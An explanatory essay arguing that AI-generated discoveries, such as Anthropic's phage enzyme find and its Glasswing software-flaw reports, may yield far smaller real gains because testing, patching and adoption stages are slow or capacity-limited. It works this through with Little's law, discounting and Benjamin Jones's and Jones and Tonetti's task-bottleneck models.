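# Why abundant AI-generated discoveries might fail to produce real gains

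## What the argument says and the terms it uses

AI systems now produce research results, from mathematical proofs to candidate enzymes, much faster than people did a few years ago. A result makes people healthier or richer only after someone tests it, turns it into something usable and sells it, and other people adopt it and change how they work. According to one argument, these later steps limit the benefits of research more than the supply of results does. If so, a large rise in discoveries would bring a much smaller rise in benefits, and many of the extra discoveries would be delayed or never used. Optimists reply that AI will speed up the later steps too. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, forecast in 2024 that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

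### From a find to a benefit

A find from Anthropic's own biology laboratory illustrates the distance between a discovery and a real gain. On 23 September 2026 the company announced that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had found an undescribed enzyme system in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. The team asked the agents to look for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Over 21.5 hours, with no human input, the agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 candidate partner families and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent had noticed an enzyme gene beside a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced DNA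 repeats. CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, has a similar layout, in which the row encodes a set of RNA guides.

Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. At the time of the announcement, they had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs, and they did not know what the system does. As Bassi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, it is therefore unclear whether the system is useful. The credit is also disputed, though the remaining work is the same whoever deserves it. Hunt (2026) covers the dispute in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reports a University of Copenhagen researcher's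 claim that the team there had been sharing its work with Claude, Anthropic's model, and that the new finding matches that work.

A lot of work can remain between a discovery and a real gain. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, lists what experiments still have to settle before the enzyme system an AI agent found could become a tool: what the short RNAs target, what the partner protein does, and how the whole system is regulated. People have to do those experiments in a laboratory, and someone has to decide that this family of enzymes deserves the laboratory's next year more than its rivals do. Engineers would then have to get the system working in cells where it did not evolve and show that it does something existing editing tools do badly. A reagent for research laboratories would need a manufacturer and customers willing to learn a new method.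 Before it could help patients, a medicine would need clinical trials, a regulator's approval, a price that insurers or health services will pay, and hospitals able to give it.

The enzyme system is already a *discovery*, meaning a new result, design or method, whether or not anyone has used it. *Translation* is all the work between a discovery and its routine use: selecting, testing, developing, selling, adopting and embedding. A *realised gain* is an improvement in output, health or welfare that comes from a discovery in use, and the enzyme system has not yet produced one.

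*Throughput* and *lag* are two measures of translation that are easy to confuse. Throughput is the number of discoveries that reach use per year, while lag is the time a discovery takes to get from one stage to another. A long lag does not by itself limit throughput, just as a long motorway can still carry many cars. Throughput is restricted by a *capacity limit*, the maximum number of discoveries a stage can handle per year.

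A *bottleneck* is a stage or task whose slowness holds back the whole process even when the others speed up. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues behind Anthropic's announcement, uses the word for a problem that the agents helped to solve. It explains that conventional software finds only the kinds of novelty its designers specified in advance, so human experts have to look through the data for anything odd, and their effort does not scale with the databases. The agents took over much of that inspection, but their 21.5-hour search did not speed up the human review and laboratory work that the 19 reports then needed.

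### Invention, innovation and diffusion

The best-known account of such stages for AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside summary that both men reviewed in draft, describes the sequence. Invention produces new methods, such as a way of training models. Innovation turns methods into products with a practical use. In diffusion, individuals and firms first choose to use the products, and then processes, organisations, laws and norms change to suit them.

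Each stage has its own speed limits. Narayanan briefly lists them in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide deck based on the essay. The table shows them alongside counterparts for the enzyme system.

| Stage | Narayanan's example from AI | What slows it | Counterpart for the enzyme system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Herding of researchers | Finding the enzymes and learning what they do |
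| Innovation | An AI code editor | The gap between capability and reliability | Building a working tool or medicine |
| Diffusion: early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning curves, safety | The first laboratories or clinics to use it |
| Diffusion: adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisational change, laws and norms | Trained staff, payment rules, new routines |

The reliability gap is the difference between doing a task impressively and doing it correctly every time. GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this tells us very little about whether it can practise law. Closing the gap usually takes experience in the field. The chess program AlphaZero surpassed every human player after three hours of play against itself, whereas self-driving cars have needed some two decades of driving,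 collecting data and improving. A related safety problem slows early adoption, because tests before release miss some failures. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal validation, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Institutions can delay adoption even longer. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 follow-up, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious to everyone.

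The essay uses the word "diffusion" for several things that need separate names. *Adoption* is the decision of one person, firm or country to start using a technology. *Diffusion*, in the narrower sense, is the technology's spread across many users over time. *Intensity of use* is how much adopters use it, which can be low even when adoption is widespread. In a survey the essay cites, 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but this use came to only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. *Embedding* means changing routines, skills, equipment and rules so that a technology yields its benefit. An organisation's success at any of these depends partly on its *absorptive capacity*, which is its ability to recognise, understand and apply outside knowledge.

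Narayanan and Kapoor apply the scheme to AI itself, treating the model as the invention and its use as what spreads. When the scheme is applied to AI's discoveries instead, AI does the inventing, and an enzyme, drug or alloy must pass through the later stages. A hospital that uses no AI can prescribe a drug that AI found, so slow adoption of AI need not mean slow adoption of its discoveries. Similarly, how quickly people adopted chatbots is a poor guide to how quickly manufacturers will switch to a new material.

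### The four premises

The argument about discoveries needs four premises:

1. AI raises the number of discoveries by more than it raises the capacity of the later stages.
2. A discovery yields gains only when someone uses it.
3. The later stages have capacity limits and are not merely slow.
4. A larger pool of discoveries to choose from does not improve what gets through by enough to compensate.

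Conclusion: realised gains grow far less than discoveries do.

Premise 1 is about relative growth, so it can hold even if AI makes clinical trials or factory design considerably faster, as long as discoveries multiply faster still.

The argument depends on premise 3 more than it seems to, and this premise is the easiest to take for granted. If every discovery took fifteen years to reach use, but any number could be developed at once, a tenfold rise in discoveries would still lead to a tenfold rise in discoveries reaching use, fifteen years later. People who wanted the benefits sooner would be disappointed, but no discoveries would be wasted. Most of the speed limits on Narayanan's list look like delays of this kind. For example, a thousand firms can learn to use a new technology at the same time. So someone could accept everything *AI as Normal Technology* says about slow change and still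 reject the conclusion that gains grow far less than discoveries. That conclusion also requires showing that the later stages run short of something, such as trial sites, regulators' time, investors' money or managers' attention.

Premise 4 is about the quality of discoveries. If a country can bring only fifty new drugs a year into use, finding ten times as many candidates will not raise that number, but it may let developers pick fifty much better ones. Whether it does depends on how much the candidates differ in quality and how well developers can tell good ones from bad before paying for the tests.

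### Whether an unused discovery is worth anything

Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, since a realised gain means one that comes from a discovery in use. The dispute is over whether this definition leaves out something important, and people who fund basic research have good reasons to think it does.

The first user of a discovery is often another researcher. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) supports this point with historical examples. Restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at specific short sequences, came out of research on bacterial immune systems and later launched the biotechnology industry. Taq polymerase came from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring and became the basis of PCR, the DNA-copying method used in much of modern diagnostics. CRISPR itself was first noticed as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. The immediate usefulness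 of these finds was a poor guide to their eventual value.

The examples are fair, but they leave out the oddities that led nowhere, and without those nobody can estimate what such a find is worth on average. In each example, too, the gain came when people used something built on the find. Premise 2 therefore needs a small change to say that a discovery yields gains only when someone uses it, directly or through later discoveries. This change does little to help an optimist, because the later discovery must also get through testing, development and adoption. PCR points to a real exception, though. It sped up laboratory work on many other discoveries, and a find of that sort adds to the capacity of the later stages instead of competing for it.

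An unused discovery can also be worth keeping as an option, which its owner may use later but does not have to. If a find has probability *p* of being worth an amount *V* after *t* years, and the yearly discount rate is *r*, its expected value today is *pV*/(1 + *r*)^*t*, before the costs of storing and developing it. By this formula, a find with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worth $1 billion in twenty years, discounted at 5%, has an expected value today of about $377,000.

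However, the more abundant AI makes discoveries, the less each unused one is worth as an option, because a stored result saves its owner only the cost and delay of finding it again. That saving was enormous when a discovery took a scientist half a career. If AI agents can repeat the search in a day, the stored copy is worth little more than a day's computing plus whatever laboratory work confirmed it, however large *V* is. This assumes that someone in twenty years' time will think to run the search. For a real oddity they may not, and then the stored copy keeps more of its value.

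People also value knowledge for its own sake. Many would like to know what the phage enzymes are for even if no medicine ever comes of it, and a proof in pure mathematics may never have any other value. If welfare includes understanding, such a result yields a gain without a product, a customer or a regulator. Somebody still has to read and understand it, though, and readers' time is limited too. The repaired premise holds for health and economic output. It also holds for curiosity if reading counts as use, but the route from discovery to gain is much shorter.

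### Callaghan's strong version

The working paper *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025), by Christian William Callaghan, an economist at Anglia Ruskin University, goes further than the four premises. It starts from a collapse in the marginal cost of ideation, which is the cost of producing one more idea. Callaghan argues that ideas then become superabundant and "alignment" becomes scarce, meaning the fit between ideas and human needs (AI researchers use the same word for getting AI to do what people intend). Economic value would move from people who generate ideas to people who guide, interpret and socially embed them. Carers, mentors and ethical overseers would gain standing, and universities would become centres for coordination and foresight.

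In one of the paper's models, a field's stock of knowledge, *P*, grows with AI capacity and research labour. Uncertainty is θ = θ₀/(1 + *P*), where θ₀ is the starting level, and the probability of a successful discovery is π = 1/(1 + θ). As knowledge accumulates, uncertainty falls towards zero and the probability of success rises towards one, but this result follows from the choice of formula. If some uncertainty never went away, because living things vary or experiments are noisy, and θ could not drop below 1, the probability of success would never rise above one half, however much AI was added. Callaghan describes the models in a footnote as "conceptual tools designed to stimulate discourse".

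Callaghan's most important assumption here is that ideation will be increasingly automated while matching ideas to needs "remains cognitively, socially, and ethically complex". This is a stronger form of premise 1, and Callaghan assumes it from the start, so the paper's results cannot count as evidence for it. The people who embed ideas might also capture most of the value whether total gains were enormous or tiny, so their earnings don't measure how much good gets done. They would keep their advantage only while their skills stayed scarce. If AI also learned which ideas a clinic or a factory needs and how to fit them in, the price of that work would fall, just as Callaghan expects the price of ideas to fall.

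## Delay, limited capacity and waste

The argument's third premise is that the later stages have capacity limits and are not merely slow. This can take decades to test. Suppose researchers make 100 discoveries a year and AI raises this to 1,000. If translation takes 20 years but has no capacity limit, throughput stays at 100 a year for two decades and then rises to 1,000. Now suppose translation is quick once it starts, but there are only enough laboratories, staff and money for 5 discoveries a year. Throughput then stays at 5 a year after AI arrives, and the queue grows by 995 a year instead of 95.

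The table follows both cases, counting only the discoveries that have joined the backlog since the rise.

| Years since the rise | 20-year lag, no ceiling: reaching use per year | Added to the backlog | Ceiling of 5 a year: reaching use per year | Added to the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9,000 | 5 | 9,950 |
| 19 | 100 | 17,100 | 5 | 18,905 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 18,000 | 5 | 29,850 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 18,000 | 5 | 39,800 |

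In either case, an observer would see much the same thing for almost twenty years. Use would not rise at all, and the backlog would grow by thousands. The two cases would look different only after the lag ended, so evidence of slow diffusion gathered before then is consistent with both.

### Little's law

Little's law relates the size of a backlog to the time items spend in it. The formula is *L* = λ*W*, where *L* is the average number of items waiting, λ is the number arriving per year and *W* is the average wait in years. John Little published his paper on the law in 1961, and *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (2011) gives cars at a toll booth and people in a cafeteria line as examples of the items. The law holds for any number of servers and any order of service, and any two of the terms determine the third. A textbook chapter, *Little's Law*, applies it to a wine collector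 who keeps about 160 bottles and buys 96 a year. She can calculate, without dating any labels, that a bottle stays in the rack for an average of a year and eight months.

If discoveries take 20 years to reach use and capacity is unlimited, 100 discoveries a year means 2,000 in progress at any time, and 1,000 a year means 20,000. An economy can therefore have 20,000 unused discoveries without wasting any.

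A small backlog can also hide a lot of waste, because discoveries leave it when people give up on them as well as when people use them. Little's law applies when departures keep up with arrivals over the long run. If 1,000 discoveries arrive each year and only 5 can be used, departures keep up only if people give up on most of them. Suppose they do, and the average discovery spends three years in the queue before somebody uses or forgets it. The backlog then settles at 3,000, far below 20,000, even though 995 of every 1,000 discoveries are never used.

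### What a delay costs

Delay reduces the value of a gain even if the gain eventually arrives in full. Under the discounting formula given earlier, at a rate of 5%, a gain 15 years away keeps about 48% of its value and one 45 years away keeps about 11%. Economists have measured adoption lags of both lengths. The result depends heavily on the rate, since at 2% the gain 45 years away keeps 41%.

A long enough delay can shrink the benefit of extra discoveries even if there is no ceiling. Suppose again that discoveries rise tenfold, that every discovery that reaches use is worth the same, and that future gains are discounted at 5%. With a 20-year lag, the present value of all future gains rises 4.4-fold instead of tenfold. With a 45-year lag, it only doubles. If gains are counted in present value, delay alone is therefore enough to support a good part of the argument's conclusion.

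Delay and limited capacity still call for different remedies. If translation is merely slow, paying for more discoveries now is a sensible investment in later gains. If one stage of translation is already at capacity, the same money would do more good spent on that stage.

Economists have asked how much delay weakens the case for research as a whole. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2020) compares what a society spends on innovation with all the benefits it gets back, including those that go to imitators and customers. If one year's spending permanently raises productivity by a fraction *g*, then at a discount rate *r* the gain is worth *g*/*r* as a share of national income. Dividing that by the share of income spent gives the benefit per dollar. A Marginal Revolution blog post about the paper, with the same title (2020), uses growth of 1.8%, a discount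 rate of 5% and spending of 2.7% of GDP, which gives (0.018/0.05)/0.027, or about $13.30 for each dollar spent.

That calculation assumes the benefits arrive at once. Jones and Summers also assess diffusion delays and other complications, such as the capital investment that new ideas need before anyone can use them. They conclude that even on conservative assumptions the benefits are many times the cost. Delay alone is unlikely to overturn this conclusion. By rough arithmetic, if every benefit came 20 years after the spending, $13.30 would fall to about $5. With a delay of about 53 years, a dollar of research would only pay for itself.

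Jones and Summers's figure, though, is an average return on all the research a country does, including failures, while the argument about abundant discoveries concerns the return on extra ones. If only 5 discoveries a year can get through, those 5 might repay the whole research budget many times over, and the next 900 would add only a chance of picking a better 5. The average return could still be high, so the figure gives no reason to think that ten times the discoveries would bring anything like ten times the benefit.

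### Four fates of an unused discovery

A discovery that nobody is using today may still have any of four fates:

- **Used later.** The loss is the delay, at whatever discount rate one accepts.
- **Superseded.** Something better comes along first, as when a more effective drug makes a candidate pointless. The loss is the cost of the search, plus any good the discovery could have done in the meantime.
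- **Duplicated.** Another team finds the same thing and the gain arrives by their route, so the loss is roughly the cost of searching twice.
- **Never used.** The loss is the entire gain, if there was one to be had. Many unused results are wrong or trivial, and nobody loses anything by ignoring those beyond the cost of finding and checking them.

Telling these apart requires records of each discovery, with its date and the date and reason it left the queue. The same records would allow a direct test for a ceiling on how many discoveries can reach use in a given time. The test compares the share of one year's discoveries that reached use within a fixed time with the share for a later year that had many more discoveries. The share stays the same if translation is only slow, but falls if there is a ceiling, for example from 5 out of 100 to 5 out of 1,000.

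The fixed time has to be longer than the lag, which means waiting decades for medicines but can mean waiting only months for software.

### Software flaws in 2026

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use to break in. Once a flaw is found, translation means confirming it is real, telling the people responsible for the program, writing a patch to fix it and getting users to install the patch. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects its Mythos model to search for flaws. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software, which anyone may use and change. It reports flaws to the maintainers, the programmers who look after each project and are often volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of these findings.

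Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger as it stood on 2 November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it held 7,349 entries: 217 marked as fixed, 4,866 others reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that since early September Anthropic had found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws and recorded only 15 more fixes, which Garrity calls "damning".

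The count of 217 fixes is probably too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the same figures, points out that the 217 includes only flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Even by the higher count, only about one in eight of the 5,087 reported flaws has a patch.

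On 22 May, the dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, according to a message on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives a figure of 421 patches by late August. Maintainers therefore patched roughly 100 flaws a month both before and after August, even though the number of reported flaws more than tripled between May and November, which suggests that patching may have reached a limit. At that pace, the 4,458 reported flaws still without a patch would take almost four years to clear, if all of them deserved one.

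That looks like a limit on patching, but a delay would look much the same this early. The patched share of all reports rose from 6% in May to 12% in November. Anthropic (2026) calls patches a "lagging indicator" because they take a long time to create, but this explains unpatched flaws reported in October better than those reported in May.

The evidence for a capacity limit is stronger one stage earlier, where people check whether the flaws are real. By 2 November Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates, and the outside security firms it pays had reviewed 6,376 of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the number reviewed by 26 August as 5,008. Combined with VulnCheck's figures, this means that between those dates the models added almost nine candidates for each one the firms reviewed. Anthropic also has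 confirmed flaws that it has not reported because it lacks the capacity. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

Anthropic offers to send maintainers its findings before any person has checked them. This gets the reports out of Anthropic's queue, but somebody still has to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. Of the 34 that the project had published, 19 were not security flaws, 6 were of low severity and 9 were awaiting a decision. Time spent on those 19 could have gone into patches, so past a certain point additional reports can reduce the number of fixes. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of minor and medium flaws only as public issues, a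 change KIberblick attributes to the "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

The ledger only partly shows which of the four fates the flaws met. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of the company's own findings, so the 1,654 duplicates show only that its models found the same bug more than once. They don't support Garrity's reading of the jump in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic withholds them. Garrity's earlier count of 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them is better evidence of overtaking, whether the patch came because somebody else had reported the bug or because the code had changed anyway. Nobody can yet say how many of the 4,866 reported flaws not marked fixed will be used later and how many never will.

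### When capacity grows

Companies that fix their own software have done much better than the open-source projects. Microsoft used to fix about 100 flaws a month. It fixed nearly 1,000 in September and more than 1,400 in October (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*), then 1,093 in November (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Its capacity therefore grew about tenfold within a year and has stayed near that level for three months. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix the flaws.

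Other firms show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In May Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). All these firms own the code, pay the programmers and can order them to drop other work. A volunteer with a job and a family can't free up time in the same way, even with the same AI tools. Much of the limit on how many flaws open-source projects can fix probably comes from how little anyone pays for maintenance, and that funding could rise sooner than the work gets easier. AI has also begun to write proofs that rule out some kinds of flaw.

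A patch does nothing until users install it, however, and Microsoft's extra output has moved some of the queue to its customers. Krebs notes that corporate security teams often have to test updates one by one, in case a fix breaks other software, and that the huge monthly batches are straining them. They can skip some of the tests, but then they risk installing a fix that breaks something. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) describe a run of November failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US agencies. They write that the race to patch flaws found by AI can cause glitches of its own. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the outage at the National Security Agency, though the government said there was no sign that the outages were connected.

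*Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning from former security officials about haste and downtime. A count of patches therefore overstates the gain whenever people reached that count by testing less, though none of this evidence measures how much downtime hurried patching causes.

### How many of the flaws mattered

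*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports VulnCheck's estimate that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws. If that share held for the 5,087 flaws Anthropic has reported, attackers would exploit about 71 of them. If maintainers knew which 71, they could patch them within a month at the present pace, and the rest of the backlog would be nearly harmless. The share is lower in VulnCheck's tally of published flaws credited to Anthropic, where attackers have exploited 2 of 442.

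But nobody knows in advance which 71. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, whom Krebs quotes, advises companies to start with the 26 Microsoft flaws that a US government agency added to its list of known exploited flaws in 2026. This is good advice, but the agency lists a flaw only after somebody has used it in an attack. The severity ratings in the reports don't help much either. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare Claude's ratings with the maintainers', Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

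The 1.4% also understates the value of patching, since a flaw that maintainers fix before attackers learn of it counts as unexploited. The share has held steady while the number of recorded flaws has more than doubled in a year, so the number exploited must have roughly doubled too. By that measure, the extra flaws people are finding with AI are no more trivial than the old ones.

Unlike an unused drug candidate, an unpatched flaw can also do harm during the delay, because attackers have AI models too and can use them to find the same flaw. A 5% discount rate would therefore greatly understate the loss from a delay of several years.

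## How much faster the whole goes when one stage becomes very fast

AI made the search for software flaws many times faster in 2026, while volunteer maintainers kept patching at about the same pace. How much one very fast stage speeds up a whole process depends on how the stages combine, and economists have several formulas for this. If one stage becomes ten times faster, the formulas' results range from a tenfold speedup of the whole process to no speedup at all.

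### Four stages multiplied together

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: finding a question, forming an idea that might answer it, designing something specific to try, and testing it. In the search for a drug, the question might be which protein is malfunctioning, and the idea a way of blocking it. A design is then one particular molecule, and the test shows whether it binds to the protein. The model multiplies the stages together:

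research productivity = question × idea × design × testing

Multiplying this by the number of scientists gives the growth rate of knowledge.

Agrawal and colleagues write that a bottleneck at any stage can lower productivity. This is true when the four stages are multiplied together, since halving the testing term halves the total. But a tenfold gain in design also raises the total tenfold, even if the other three stages don't change. Multiplying the stages therefore doesn't account for AI proposing molecules faster than anyone can test them.

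Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, says that AI has transformed design in drug discovery and the bottleneck has moved to clinical trials. This is plausible, but it does not follow from the formula. The formula simply multiplies its terms, so a further doubling of design productivity speeds up the whole by the same factor after AI has transformed design as before. The gains would shrink only if the testing term fell as untested designs piled up, and the formula does not link the two.

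A stage can be a bottleneck only if doing more of the other stages cannot make up for a shortage of it. Suppose a team does one project at a time, and each of the four stages takes three months. If design becomes ten times faster, a project takes 9.3 months instead of 12, so the team completes 1.29 times as many projects in the same time. Instant design would raise this only to 1.33. Computer scientists call this calculation Amdahl's law. Suppose instead that each stage has its own department, and each department can handle 100 projects a year. Making the design department ten times faster then adds no output, because the other three can still handle only 100.

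Oettl thinks software is different because its testing is digital too, so AI can repeat all four stages thousands of times without any physical work. This is true of code that a computer can check by running it. The software flaws are a partial exception, because people still had to confirm the reports and decide what to patch.

### Benjamin Jones's model

Benjamin Jones, the co-author with Summers of the estimate of returns to innovation, covers all these cases with one formula. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks, numbered *j* from 0 to 1, and writes the rate of progress as

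Ż = ζZ^φ [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

*Z* is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as survival with a heart condition or a factory's productivity, and Ż is how fast it improves. r(j) is the amount of task *j* that gets done. ζ is a constant, and φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as *Z* rises.

The expression in square brackets, together with its exponent, is an average of the tasks, and θ determines the type of average. This θ is unrelated to the one in Callaghan's model. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, in which a lot of one task makes up for little of another. At θ = 0 it is the geometric mean, which, like the four-stage product, has no ceiling. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, as in Amdahl's law, and as θ becomes very negative the average approaches the smallest value. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, so the tasks that people do least of matter most.

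People can do every task, while machines can do a share γ of them. "Machines" here means microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. *M* is the machines' average productivity at the tasks they do, and *H* is people's productivity. A unit of machine input costs μ and a unit of labour costs the wage, *w*.

A laboratory with a fixed budget spreads its money across tasks to get the most progress. If a unit of some task costs *c*, the best amount to spend on that task is proportional to c^b, where b = θ/(θ − 1). With θ = −1, *b* is one half, so a task that costs four times as much per unit gets twice the money. Progress is then proportional to the budget divided by J^(1/b), where

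J = γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b

The first term comes from the machines' tasks and the second from people's. Since spending is proportional to c^b, the first term's share of *J* equals the machines' share of the research budget, *s*. This is convenient because statistical agencies already collect figures on research spending.

Now let machines become λ times as productive. The first term shrinks by a factor of λ^(−b), so *J* falls to 1 − (1 − λ^(−b))s of its old value. Progress therefore speeds up by a factor of

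η = (1 − (1 − λ^(−b))s)^(−1/b)

In the US and other rich countries, labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending, which suggests that *s* is about one third. With θ = −1, a hundredfold gain in machine productivity makes λ^(−b) equal to 0.1 and the outer bracket 0.7, so η is 1/0.49, or about 2.04. An infinite gain would raise η only to 2.25. The first hundredfold gain therefore provides most of the speedup in progress that better machines can bring.

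The 2.25 is the product of two gains of 1.5 each. At θ = −1, machine tasks account for a third of what holds progress back, so removing that third makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory also no longer has to pay for machines, and can spend the savings on 50% more human work. The second gain assumes the laboratory can hire more researchers at the same wage. If good researchers are scarce, or every laboratory tries to hire them at once, the ceiling is closer to 1.5.

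AI cannot replace every machine, either. A third of research spending goes on non-labour inputs, but these include buildings, materials and telescopes. If AI does half of the machine tasks, it speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.44, even if it is infinitely productive.

A 44% speed-up is far below what AI companies forecast, but it would still be an enormous change. It would raise productivity growth from 1.8% a year to 2.6%. Jones calculates that after 150 years at that rate, people would be about 50 times as rich as they are today.

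### Doing more of the tasks

The ceiling rises much more when AI takes over tasks that people do now. If people keep a fraction ρ of their present tasks and machine productivity is unlimited, progress speeds up by a factor of (ρ(1 − s))^(−1/b). If AI takes over 90% of human tasks, ρ is 0.1 and the ceiling rises from 2.25 to 225.

The table uses Jones's full formula, with θ = −1, *s* = 1/3 and machines doing half of all tasks at the start.

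| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Machines no better than now | 10 times better | 100 times better | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |

To speed up research a lot, AI has to become more capable and also take over more of the work. Research would go 2.25 times faster if machines had unlimited ability at the tasks they already do, or if machines no better than today's took over every human task. A tenfold speed-up, which Jones uses as the test of "transformative" AI, requires AI to take over roughly half of human research tasks or more, however capable it is. Even the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Amodei has imagined would fall short of tenfold if more than half of researchers' work cannot be done inside a computer.

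The overall speedup therefore varies by field. In pure mathematics, nearly all of the work is thinking, so the bottom row of the table is a reasonable guide to what could happen. Drug development involves far more physical experiments, and a trial has to wait to see whether patients get better.

The multiples also describe only the first burst of progress. Jones reads the evidence on economic growth and computer chips as showing that the best discoveries come early and later ones are harder to make. If so, the growth rate gradually falls back after the jump.

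### Beyond the laboratory

Jones's model covers research tasks, which can include building and testing a prototype. It leaves out winning customers and whether a hospital or factory adopts the result. The research evidence does not justify extending the formula to the whole route from discovery to realised gain.

Suppose discovery made up a tenth of all spending on that route and θ were still −1. Unlimited free discoveries would then make gains arrive 23% faster. If discovery made up half of the spending, gains would arrive four times as fast. The argument that abundant discoveries might fail to produce real gains holds only if the true share is closer to a tenth than to a half, and nobody has measured that share for the economy as a whole.

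Both figures are probably too high, because they are calculated as if the money saved on discovery were spent on the later stages. A single laboratory can move its budget that way, but when a biotechnology company finds molecules more cheaply, the saving does not go into a hospital's training budget. Without that transfer, the gains would be 11% and twofold. Spending is also a poor measure of stages that are slow but cheap, since a year spent waiting for a committee costs little but delays every later stage.

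Jones describes a "double bottleneck", in which a speed-up in one research field is limited a second time when it reaches the wider economy. Each field improves its own product, such as solar cells or heart drugs, but the economy needs many products together. People who can buy almost free software still need housing and food, so they spend a growing share of their income on whatever has not become cheaper, and the slow sectors hold back overall growth. Similarly, curing every cancer would add fewer years of life than one might hope, because people would go on to die of heart disease or dementia.

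### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Charles (Chad) Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford University have modelled this second average in the most detail. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), they call the slow tasks "weak links". Instead of θ they use σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Since σ = 1/(1 − θ), a θ of −1 is the same as a σ of 0.5. Their preferred σ of 0.3 corresponds to a θ of about −2.3, a tighter bottleneck than Benjamin Jones's.

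Suppose AI became infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changed. GDP would be larger by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. All the work that people could do remotely on a computer makes up about a third of GDP. Doing that work infinitely well would raise GDP by about 18% if σ is 0.3.

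This last figure is sensitive to σ. If σ is 0.5, it becomes 50%, which Agrawal and colleagues quote from a 2026 essay by Chad Jones. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes the published version of that essay, in which replacing half of all economic inputs raises GDP by 19%. The formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2. Jones presents these figures as illustrations, and they should not be read as forecasts.

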